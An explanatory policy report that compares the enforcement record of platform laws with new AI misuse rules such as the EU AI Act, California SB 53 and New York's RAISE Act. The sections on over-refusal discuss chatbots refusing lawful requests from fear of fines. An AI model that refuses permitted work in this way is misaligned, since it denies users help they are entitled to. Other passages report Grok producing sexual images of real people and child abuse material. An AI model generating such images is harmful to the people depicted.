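# What the Enforcement Record of Online Platform Laws Predicts About AI Misuse Regulation

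## Platform laws and the AI misuse rules that borrow from them

Platform laws impose duties on services that host or rank other people's content, such as social networks, video sites, marketplaces and search engines. The United States enacted the first influential one in 1998, for copyright. Germany set deadlines for deleting illegal posts in 2017, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have since passed broader laws that cover almost every kind of illegal material and require companies to assess risks and answer to a regulator. Legislators have now turned to AI misuse, meaning a person's use of an AI system to cause harm, such as by making sexual deepfakes, running scams or planning an attack. Their new rules reuse many of the older duties, in places almost word for word, so the record of enforcing platform laws may help predict how enforcement of the AI rules will go.

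Platform laws and AI misuse rules should be compared duty by duty rather than as whole statutes, because each statute combines duties that work in different ways. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires a large social network to delete illegal posts, explain its deletions, study the effects of its ranking algorithms and, in some cases, notify the police. A rule for AI developers may copy only one of these duties. Five duties recur in these laws and rules.

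### The five duties

Removal after notice, usually called notice and takedown, requires a host to delete an item once somebody reports it. The model comes from American copyright law. When a record label finds a pirated song and sends the host a notice identifying the file, the host must remove it promptly or risk being held liable for the infringement. The host has no duty to search for pirated files itself. The EU took the same approach in its E-Commerce Directive of 2000. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* (2025) explains that a host was not liable for users' material if it did not know the material was illegal, or if it acted quickly once it found out. The European Court of Justice limited this protection to services that handle the material neutrally rather than playing an active part in it.

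Some laws set a deadline for that duty. Germany's law of 2017 gave social networks 24 hours from a complaint to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts. An EU regulation on terrorist content, applicable since June 2022, allows one hour after an order by a national authority. Who makes the decision probably matters more than the number of hours. In Germany a moderator at the company had to judge whether a post broke the criminal code, whereas under the EU regulation an official has already made the judgment. The German rule leaves more room for over-removal, the removal of lawful content because a platform fears penalties or judges wrongly.

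Systemic risk assessments regulate a service as a whole rather than single posts. The company must analyse in writing the harms that its service may cause across society. According to the summary in Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the risks covered by the Act include the spread of illegal content and effects on elections, public security, gender-based violence, children and health. The company must then reduce the risks it finds, but it need not eliminate them. According to *Cards on the table* (2026), an overview from the Berlin research institute HIIG, the company should be able to demonstrate that it worked to minimise them.

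Public transparency reports let outsiders see how a company polices its service. The Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to publish yearly figures on their content moderation, including their use of automated tools, but exempts very small firms from most such duties.

Reports to police or other authorities concern people and events rather than posts. A United States law requires online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their systems to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. Providers must report the material even if they delete it, because the purpose is to find the person who uploaded it.

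### Five platform laws

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, an internet host avoids damages for its users' copyright infringements if it removes material after a proper notice, keeps a policy for cutting off repeat infringers and names an agent to receive complaints. A user who disagrees can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material unless the complainant goes to court. No regulator enforces these conditions, and the Act sets no fine for breaking them. A host that ignores notices loses its protection, and the copyright owner can then sue for up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed.

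Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. Besides the 24-hour rule, it set a general limit of seven days for less obviously illegal content and required regular public reports on complaints. The Federal Office of Justice could fine a company up to €50 million. Germany repealed most of the Act in May 2024, when EU law replaced it.

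The American sex-trafficking law FOSTA (2018) narrowed Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what users post, so that trafficking victims and state prosecutors could bring certain cases against websites. The law also made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. Prosecutors and private plaintiffs enforce FOSTA, which has no notice, deadline or reporting requirements.

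The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets duties in four tiers, as described in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*. Every intermediary must explain its moderation rules and report on them. Hosts must also run a channel for notices, give reasons for removals, and tell the police when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Online platforms must also let users contest decisions. Very large services, meaning platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, form the top tier and must assess systemic risks and undergo independent audits. The European Commission supervises that tier, and national authorities handle most of the rest. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Peers notes that a very large service can avoid a fine by offering commitments, which the Commission then makes binding.

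The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) covers search engines and user-to-user services, where users can encounter content from other users. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce it, and remove such content swiftly once they know of it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to order business disruption measures, which cut a service off from payments, advertising or British internet users. The illegal-content duties took effect only in March 2025, so the British enforcement record is short.

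The DMCA and FOSTA expose a company to lawsuits or prosecution over particular conduct by its users. NetzDG, the DSA and the Online Safety Act let a regulator fine a company for running a deficient system, even if no single post would justify the fine. The newer AI rules mostly follow the second approach.

### The AI misuse rules

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its start dates need care, because an amending regulation of July 2026, the "Digital Omnibus", moved several of them. That text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not touch the dates for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. And it added a ban on nudification tools, software that turns a photograph of a clothed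 person into a fake nude or sexual image. In the United States Congress has legislated on sexual images, while the states have written the rules for developers of the most powerful models. As of December 2026 the main rules are these:

| Rule | Duty | Who must comply | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Start date | Platform-law duty it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Document the model, publish a summary of training data, keep a copyright policy | Companies that place such models on the EU market | On release, then kept current | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | AI Office of the European Commission | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Public transparency reports |
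| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Developers of the most capable models, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Incidents: without undue delay | As above | AI Office | As above | Systemic risk assessment; reports to authorities |
| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Do not supply or use AI for sexual images of real people without consent, or for child sexual abuse material | Providers and professional users of AI systems | None; applies continuously | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | AI Office or national authorities, depending on the system | 2 December 2026 | Reducing assessed risks; in part, removal after notice |
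| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report critical safety incidents | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; most duties only above $500 million annual revenue | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | $1 million per violation | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | Transparency reports; risk assessment; reports to authorities |
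| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, plus registration with the state | Large developers of frontier models | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | As for SB 53 |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove intimate images published without consent, real or AI-made, and known identical copies | Public sites and apps built around user content | 48 hours after a valid request | About $53,000 per violation | Federal Trade Commission | 19 May 2026 for removal; 19 May 2025 for the crime of publishing | Removal against a deadline |

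The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could be fined for ignoring them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. Incident reports, which AI developers must send to an authority after a serious harm or near miss, have the same role here as reports to the police in platform law. A voluntary code of practice helps define "without undue delay" for these reports, with limits of two to fifteen days depending on the harm.

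The nudification ban is the rule in the table that deals most directly with a single kind of misuse. It covers suppliers whose systems are intended to make sexual images of real people. It also covers suppliers whose systems were built for something else, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier has no adequate safeguards against them. The preamble lists possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and providing a channel for complaints. A supplier must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. This applies notice and takedown to software, but the reported item is now a weakness in a system, so one fix may stop many images.

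The ban applies to users only if they are "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore falls under criminal law instead. The ban is also weaker against small firms, because the maximum fine depends on the size of the firm. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the general maximum as €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the Act uses whichever is lower. A two-person company selling a nudification app with €200,000 in yearly sales would face a fine of at most €14,000, which it might treat as a business expense, though an order to leave the market would hurt more.

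The EU needed the ban because the DSA covers only part of the problem. The DSA can apply to an AI tool built into a platform it covers, such as the chatbot Grok on X, but not to a standalone nudification app, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). On the same date, a grace period ended for generative AI systems already on the market, whose output must now carry a machine-readable mark.

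California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. Newsom also commissioned the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which derived its principles partly from historical analysis. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out SB 1047's yearly outside audits, 72-hour window for reporting incidents, requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and penalties scaled to computing cost. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, its central requirements are that a company publish a safety framework, review it every year, and issue a report on each new or modified frontier model before release.

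SB 53 targets much larger harms than platform laws do. According to METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, it covers events that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as biological weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill also creates a confidential channel for developers to submit summaries of the risks from using their own models in-house, and it exempts certain reports from the state's public-records law. SB 53 thus shows a company's plans to the public and its incidents to officials, while the DSA mostly puts this information in one place.

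New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, originally contained broader obligations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of changes, and wrote in a memorandum that the draft lacked specificity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments of 27 March 2026 brought the Act close to California's and gave the state's Department of Financial Services wide powers, including the power to write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office inside the department will do that work and that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

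New York's rules are stricter than California's on several points. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they reasonably believe one has occurred, while California gives them 15 days, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The same organisation's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* adds that large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts with the department before operating a frontier model in New York, and must pay fees towards the cost of supervision. The DSA likewise charges very large services a supervisory fee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the attorney general can sue for missed reports and false statements, but private citizens cannot.

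Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* identifies it as the first of the three state laws to require third-party audits, which the DSA already requires of very large services.

The US Take It Down Act requires sites to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic AI-made fakes. This duty comes entirely from the platform law tradition, and its deadline is shorter than the DMCA's "expeditiously" and longer than NetzDG's 24 hours. The Act does not regulate AI developers, whereas the EU ban regulates the tools that make the images.

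ChatGPT is already subject to both kinds of law. According to Peers, the Commission designated it as a very large search engine under the DSA in August 2026, so OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of the service under the DSA and those of the underlying model under the AI Act.

### When an old law can predict a new one

A past law is a useful guide to a future one when the company has the same duty, incentives and enforcer under both. Some rules in the table meet these conditions much better than others.

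Of the AI misuse rules, the Take It Down Act works most like the earlier platform laws. As under NetzDG, someone complains, and an employee or a classifier must decide by a deadline whether to delete the material. The DMCA has worked the same way since 1998, but without a fixed deadline. Unlike the DMCA, the Take It Down Act has no counter-notice procedure through which people can get their material restored. It also protects sites that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. Forecasts based on the DMCA may therefore underestimate how much lawful material sites will remove under the Act.

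Whether a lesson from platform laws applies to AI rules depends on the incentives. NetzDG exposed companies to large fines for systematically leaving illegal posts up but none for deleting lawful ones, so a cautious company had reason to delete in doubtful cases. The nudification ban creates a similar incentive, because a supplier can be fined for images its system should not have made but not for refusing a lawful request. The ban's preamble lists lawful uses that are close to what it prohibits, including medical imaging, virtual try-on of clothes and non-realistic artistic nudes. A supplier that cannot reliably tell these apart from prohibited uses may refuse them all. Refusing legitimate requests in this way is called over-refusal, the AI counterpart of over-removal.

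SB 53 does not favor refusing over answering. It penalizes companies for failing to publish required documents, failing to report incidents, making false statements, and departing from their own published frameworks. Answering a dangerous question does not by itself trigger a fine, and neither does refusing harmless ones. The history of takedown laws is therefore a poor guide to how SB 53 will affect which questions chatbots will answer. The history of risk assessments and transparency reports is a better guide, because there too companies describe their own conduct to a regulator who knows less than they do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this arrangement on the ground that companies hold much of the technical expertise, but it also calls for government bodies to be able to check what companies say.

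The EU comes closest to having the same enforcer for platform law and AI misuse rules. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which already supervises very large services, and the Digital Omnibus gave it a procedure that closely tracks the DSA's, with preliminary findings, binding commitments, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to compel compliance. But it holds these powers only over certain systems, chiefly those whose provider also built the underlying model and those that form part of a very large service. If a small company builds a nudification app on someone else's model, the app falls to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks product safety. The Commission's record against big platforms is therefore a weak guide to how the rules will be enforced against such an app.

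The platform record is a weaker guide to the American enforcers. The Federal Trade Commission has long policed websites for deception and unfair practices, but not the removal of individual images. New York has chosen a financial regulator, whose dealings with banks and insurers may predict its conduct better than the history of social media does. California sends incident reports to an agency that responds to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The state AI laws also cover far fewer companies. Ofcom estimates that more than 100,000 services fall under the Online Safety Act, whereas KPMG expects only a few companies to meet the thresholds of the state AI laws at present. A regulator with a handful of companies to watch can know each of them well, but it also has few cases from which anyone could learn a pattern.

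Several differences between platforms and AI systems weaken the inference even where all three conditions hold. The most basic is that a platform receives content and an AI system produces it. A host can delete a post after a complaint and still prevent most of its spread, but a complaint about a generated image comes after the user has it. European law protects hosts because their role is neutral, and a company whose own model generates the content will struggle to claim that protection. In the United States, courts and scholars still dispute how far Section 230 immunity extends to a model's output. Platforms developed their practices under these protections, and AI companies may behave differently without them.

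AI developers can also have less control over their products than platforms do. A social network can always remove a post from its own servers, and removal deadlines in platform law have only ever applied to services that someone runs. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that make the model work, cannot recall the copies. The nudification ban accounts for this by making the corrective measures expected of a supplier depend on how it released the system, including open-source releases.

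Platforms make millions of removal decisions, enough for researchers to count errors and compare companies. The frontier laws focus on rare events, such as those that injure 50 people or cost $1 billion, so a year without a report under SB 53 could mean that nothing happened or that a company did not recognise an incident.

The effects of platform laws are also hard to isolate. In May 2016, before Germany passed NetzDG, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission in a voluntary code to review most hate-speech notices within 24 hours. Any fall in hateful posts after 2017 could be partly due to the German fines, the earlier promise or changes the companies were making anyway.

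The AI rules may change before they build an enforcement record of their own. California replaced one bill with a milder one, New York amended its Act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems days before most of them were due to apply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even as the states converge on requiring published safety frameworks. A platform law, France's Loi Avia, was also cut short. It would have forced companies to delete illegal content within short deadlines, but the Constitutional Council struck down its key provisions in June 2020, before they could show any effect.

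## Four predictions drawn from the platform record

Campaigners, scholars and officials have used the history of platform laws to make conflicting predictions about AI misuse rules. Child-safety groups expect large fines to reduce harm. Free-expression groups expect the same fines to make companies refuse lawful requests and monitor their users. Many specialists in EU enforcement think the outcome depends less on the statute than on the regulator's staff and willingness to act. Some lawyers and AI policy writers doubt that the record applies, because AI services generate content rather than host it as platforms do. Some of the people named below hold two of these views.

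### Credible fines reduce harm

Supporters of this prediction start from a duty of care, which obliges a company to take reasonable steps against harm it can foresee, much as an employer must keep a workplace safe. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin of the charity Carnegie UK proposed one for online services in 2018. Their proposal became the framework for the UK's Online Safety Act, according to *Response to the Australian Government’s Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*, a submission by the Online Safety Act Network, a British group that Woods advises.

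The argument is mainly about incentives. Online companies can foresee much of the harm their products cause, but prevention costs them money while their users bear the damage, so without regulation they do too little. A large and likely fine makes neglect more expensive than prevention. AI companies have the same incentives as social networks, so the same duties should work on them.

*A roadmap for a better online future* (2026), from the British suicide-prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, calls regulation "the most powerful tool" against online harm and lists AI chatbots alongside social media, gaming and messaging. Chris Sherwood, who runs the children's charity NSPCC, said in its *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks* (2025) that the government must learn from the years when social media was unregulated. *Me Myself AI* (2025), from the British charity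 Internet Matters, says platforms added safeguards only after children had come to harm, and that "we must not repeat this mistake with AI chatbots."

Australia's government plans to put this argument into law. Its *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) proposes a duty that would cover many chatbots and image generators as well as social networks and app stores. Each service would assess its risks at least once a year and act on the serious ones. A company would breach the duty by failing to take reasonable steps. A single harmful item would not be a breach in itself, but frequent ones could be evidence of one. The government describes the high penalties as a deterrent, and *Digital Duty of Care*, the law firm Mallesons' account of the later consultation, puts the maximum at A$109 million. Britain may take a shorter route. Ministers will probably use powers from two Acts of April 2026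 to bring more chatbots under the existing Online Safety Act, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

Most of the evidence these groups cite shows harm in the absence of strong rules. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* reports that Grok produced around 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in 11 days. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) discusses the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III after long romantic exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI. It also cites OpenAI figures that imply more than a million suicide-related conversations a week on the company's service, but adds that such cases do not establish that chatbots generally cause such outcomes. These cases are a strong reason to act, but they cannot show that fines would have prevented the harm.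 Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI Is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate* cites an actual regulation, the 2024 American ban on AI-voiced robocalls. The ban shows that a regulator can move fast, but not whether people then received fewer scam calls.

The same campaigners are among the harshest critics of the platform record. The Molly Rose Foundation says the Online Safety Act is failing, and blames both Ofcom's caution and the Act's wording. Ofcom may put only "clear and detailed" and "technically feasible" measures into its codes, and a company that follows the codes counts as compliant even if it cuts back protections it already had. The foundation therefore wants a duty tied to outcomes. Blaming weak laws makes its prediction harder to test, because a supporter can always say that a law that failed to reduce harm was too weak, so a fair test has to compare stricter regimes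 with looser ones.

Fraser and colleagues raise a different doubt about copying platform law. They sort the chatbot rules of Australia, New York and California into three groups: "locks and blocks" (such as age checks and content filters), measures against unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, and duties to account for safety work. No regime combines all three well. A legislator who copied only the content duties of platform law would miss harm that builds up over months of conversation in which no single message breaks a rule.

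Opponents reply that a duty broad enough to cover all this would also discourage lawful speech, a concern Mallesons notes about the Australian plan. They can also argue that AI users can switch tools. The Molly Rose Foundation itself opposes Australia's social media ban for under-16s partly because harm moves to services outside the ban.

### Penalties cause over-refusal and surveillance

Free-expression groups accept that fines change behaviour, but expect companies to block whatever is doubtful, because the law, like NetzDG, punishes them for allowing too much and not for blocking too much. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, apply this argument to the systemic-risk duties in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Those duties refer to harms to "society as a whole" without saying what would satisfy the regulator,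 so a company cannot know how much caution is enough. They note that the AI Act's code of practice lists "hateful" and "radicalizing" content among the risks to address, though some of that content is lawful. They argue that companies have already censored themselves on social media for this reason, and that the pattern "appears to be repeating itself" in AI.

Internet law scholars Eric Goldman and Sebastian Schwemer explain in *How the DMCA Anticipated the DSA's Due Process Obligations* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the oldest of the platform laws, a host keeps its protection from liability by honouring a takedown notice, whether or not the notice is right. Copyright owners automated their searches and sent floods of "robo-notices" of doubtful accuracy, while hosts faced few legal risks if they ignored users' counter-notices. The Act lets users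 sue people who send abusive notices, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the sender must have known the notice was wrong, which users can almost never prove.

Goldman and Schwemer expect some of this to recur under newer laws, even those that give users better rights. Companies will spend as little as they can on appeals, because a proper appeal may cost more than the user is worth to them. Companies also learn from an investigation what the government would like removed, whatever the statute requires.

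Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar, reaches a similar conclusion about laws framed in terms of "risk" and "design" instead of speech. Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, she describes asking ChatGPT what American and European laws of this kind require of platforms. It answered that platforms must suppress lawful expression. This is weak evidence of how companies behave, but it suggests how a nervous compliance department might read the same laws.

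The argument may be stronger for AI than for platforms. Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* points out that people use generative AI to translate, draft and adapt their own messages, so a refusal can stop somebody from speaking as well as from reading. The industry has adopted a version of this view. Character.AI, for example, invoked the First Amendment against legal claims, as members of Meta's Oversight Board wrote in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*. Over-refusal is also harder to see than over-removal. People usually notice when their post disappears, but Appel (2024) explains in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that a chatbot company moderates before the user sees anything, and the user may get a blander answer without knowing that a rule shaped it. The Digital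 Services Act requires a host to give reasons for a removal, but none of the AI misuse rules requires a developer to do so for a refusal.

Requiring chatbot companies to prevent misuse will probably lead to more surveillance of users than notice and takedown does. Under notice and takedown, a host can wait for a complaint, but a chatbot company that has to prevent misuse must examine what its users ask for, often in conversations they think of as private. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues describe a precedent in platform law, the European Commission's 2022 proposal to let authorities order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material. The EU's data protection bodies warned of "generalized and indiscriminate scanning".

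The best reply comes from the Future of Free Speech's own data. In 2025 its researchers put 512 lawful but controversial prompts to eight models and found that outright refusals were rare, and less common than in 2024. They also ranked the EU second of six jurisdictions, behind the United States, for protecting speech about and through AI. Both findings count against the claim that European rules are already silencing chatbots. But the EU could not fine model developers until August 2026, so the test came before the penalties that critics expect to cause the harm. Supporters of fines can also reply that the law could be written differently. The Australian plan sets a threshold of "serious harm" and requires any binding rules to be compatible with human rights, including freedom of expression.

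### The enforcer matters more than the text

A third group of writers thinks that both camps take enforcement for granted. A company that expects no fine has little reason to reduce harm or to refuse lawful requests. The example that shaped this view is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Putting the DSA into Practice* calls the GDPR's ambitious rules a "paper tiger" without effective enforcement, and explains that this failure led legislators to give the Commission direct power over the largest platforms. *Barriers to Strong DSA Enforcement* (Jaursch 2022) discussed obstacles to the new law within weeks of its entry into force.

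Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, makes the most direct inference from platforms to AI. The Digital Services Act's duties took effect for very large services in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks they still mattered, because companies that had treated the law as a formality adjusted when they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

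The AI Office can take similar steps. It may demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary. It may then order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A developer that withholds information or access can be fined up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

Christoph thinks the AI Office lacks the kind of staff that made the early platform cases possible. The Commission's platform team had years of experience from competition cases. The unit for the riskiest AI models is small, few outside experts can evaluate such models, and the Digital Omnibus has added to its work. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, published in December 2024, Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 people at the office, about 30 of them working on implementing the Act, and asked for more than 200. National authorities also started slowly.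 The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act had eight of 27 entries.

Weak supervision may matter most where the rules rely on codes that companies help to write. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), from a European think tank, concludes that codes under the Digital Services Act risk being "performative" without stronger monitoring. It also notes that the Commission is in an awkward position because it helps to develop the codes and later enforces the law behind them. The AI Act has the same arrangement, and the Commission has told developers that sign its code of practice to expect more trust and fewer requests for information. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) uses the Grok scandal to ask whether Europe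 needs more AI rules at all before it enforces those it has. X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, none of which assessed Grok.

Some of the platform evidence suggests that enforcement may miss the largest firms, contrary to the common claim that it will bind a few large firms and miss the rest. When the Molly Rose Foundation challenged Ofcom over Meta's chatbots, it asked why none of the regulator's more than 40 investigations concerned the large platforms of the biggest companies. A small website is easier to fine than a company with hundreds of lawyers and a friendly government. Scott, in *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude*, wrote that the Commission had publicly rebuked more Chinese companies than larger American ones, while Washington threatened tariffs over European enforcement. A shortage of staff makes selective enforcement likely,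 but which firms escape probably depends on the regulator's politics and on how hard each firm can fight.

The main reply is that no regulator can enforce a rule that does not cover the case. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), from the British regulator Ofcom, explains which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers. Some that talk with one user at a time are not covered, and more inspectors would not close that gap. Wording can also decide who gets help. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's rights advocate quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, objected that the draft nudification ban protected only identifiable people, which raised the bar for victims.

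### AI differs too much from platforms

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone states this view most clearly in Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*. Platform law assumes that users make content and the company carries it, so regulators can deal with users' posts separately from the features of the service. Grok, built into X, removed that separation by making sexual images of real people on request. Deleting each image and suspending each user leaves the tool able to make more, so the work grows with the number of images without addressing the cause.

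Cofone makes the same point about X's decision to block some prompts only in certain countries. Someone in another country can make a fake of a person in Britain and send it to Britain minutes later. He wants regulators to control what a model can do and to treat a model that readily makes illegal images as a defective product.

Notice and takedown depends on somebody seeing a pirated film or a hateful post and reporting it, and private use of AI removes that person. When a scammer drafts messages with a chatbot, or someone asks one how to make a poison, only the company could see the exchange. If the model runs on the user's own computer, nobody else could see it.

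Open-weight models, whose weights are published, make the comparison harder still. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, uses the Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an example of a policy fight over who may build, copy and distribute AI rather than over what it can do. The software developer Dries Buytaert explains in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that one provider usually keeps a hosted chatbot's weights, controls access and decides on updates. Open release can divide these roles among several organisations. A fine on the original developer then has no effect on copies that other people already run.

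The last difference is the size of the worst outcome. The Next Web reports that Commission guidance names four systemic risks for general-purpose models: help with biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber operations and large-scale manipulation. A rule against biological attacks has to work before regulators have a single case to learn from. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht reaches the opposite conclusion to Cofone. He wants policy to focus on the companies that build models and on who controls data and computing power, instead of judging AI by its outputs as product regulation does. Both think platform law has the wrong target, but a regulator could not easily follow both.

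Appel replies that these are mostly "differences in degree". She compares the two technologies feature by feature and finds that both record what users do, personalise what they see, moderate content and hide how their algorithms make decisions. Both have also drawn accusations of political bias. She therefore recommends borrowing what platforms learned by trial and error, including independent audits and access for outside researchers, which social media companies granted grudgingly and sometimes withdrew. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2024) likewise adapts remedies first proposed for social media, such as changes to liability shields and competition law.

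Cofone concedes that regulators reacted to Grok within weeks by applying existing laws to a harm everyone already recognised, and Ofcom treated Grok as a system whose design the Online Safety Act covers. This suggests that his criticism applies more to notice and takedown than to the newer duties on design and risk. Open weights also pass through repositories, which are hosts, so an authority can order them to remove files. That would slow a model's spread but would not recall existing copies. Defenders of the analogy have no comparable answer on rare disasters, because the platform record contains nothing like them.

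### Where the predictions part

Harm reduction and over-refusal can happen together, since both follow from fear of a fine. Companies can reduce harm without over-refusing if they can distinguish lawful from unlawful uses cheaply enough to block only the unlawful ones. Under the enforcement view, a regulator that fines nobody should produce little of either effect. Heavy removal of lawful content under a law with no active enforcer would count against that view, unless private lawsuits supplied the threat, as they do under the DMCA.

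The camps disagree most about risk assessments. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that the Act's broad wording gives large platforms wide discretion to define their own risks, and that groups with money and expertise shape the definitions. It borrows the idea of "secondary risk management", in which an organisation manages the risk of being blamed. A company doing that might delete too much content, or write a reassuring report and change nothing. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports that critics already call the AI Act's version of risk assessment "risk theatre".

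The table gives each camp's expectation and the finding that would count against it. Where a camp has not addressed a point, the entry follows from its premises.

| Point | Credible fines reduce harm | Penalties cause over-refusal | The enforcer matters most | The record is a poor guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harm falls once fines are likely. Against: it falls just as much where no fines apply. | Any fall comes with a loss of lawful speech. Against: harm falls and lawful speech survives. | Harm falls only at services the regulator pursues. Against: it falls equally elsewhere. | Platform results do not carry over. Against: the same duties cut AI misuse by a similar amount. |
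| Lawful content | Losses stay small if duties cover systems, not single items. Against: large losses under such duties. | Blocking of lawful material grows with the fines. Against: removals and refusals stay accurate. | Little changes where nobody expects a fine. Against: heavy removal without enforcement or lawsuits. | Model design drives refusals more than takedown law does. Against: refusals jump when platform-style duties begin. |
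| Cost | Benefits exceed costs, even for small services. Against: safe small services close. | Costs protect large incumbents. Against: small rivals comply and grow. | Firms under scrutiny pay and others ignore the rules. Against: unwatched firms spend heavily. | Costs fall on developers and miss people running copies. Against: hosts of copied models bear them too. |
| Capacity to enforce | Regulators act if the law gives them strong powers. Against: strong powers go unused. | Even informal pressure restricts speech. Against: companies ignore it. | Staff, skill and political backing decide results. Against: weak agencies do as well as strong ones. | Platform experience does not teach model testing. Against: platform regulators handle AI cases well. |
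| Risk assessments | Firms fix the risks they find if the law obliges them to. Against: they play down risks even then. | Vague risks lead firms to restrict speech. Against: assessments bring no new restrictions. | Firms produce paperwork unless somebody checks it. Against: unchecked assessments change products. | Past harms reveal little about rare disasters. Against: platform methods catch dangerous capabilities before release. |
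| Reports to authorities | Reports lead to rescues and prosecutions. Against: authorities cannot use most of them. | Firms scan private conversations and report too much. Against: reports stay few and accurate. | Reports pile up unread. Against: small agencies act on most of them. | Authorities learn only what the developer notices. Against: outsiders bring most AI cases to light. |
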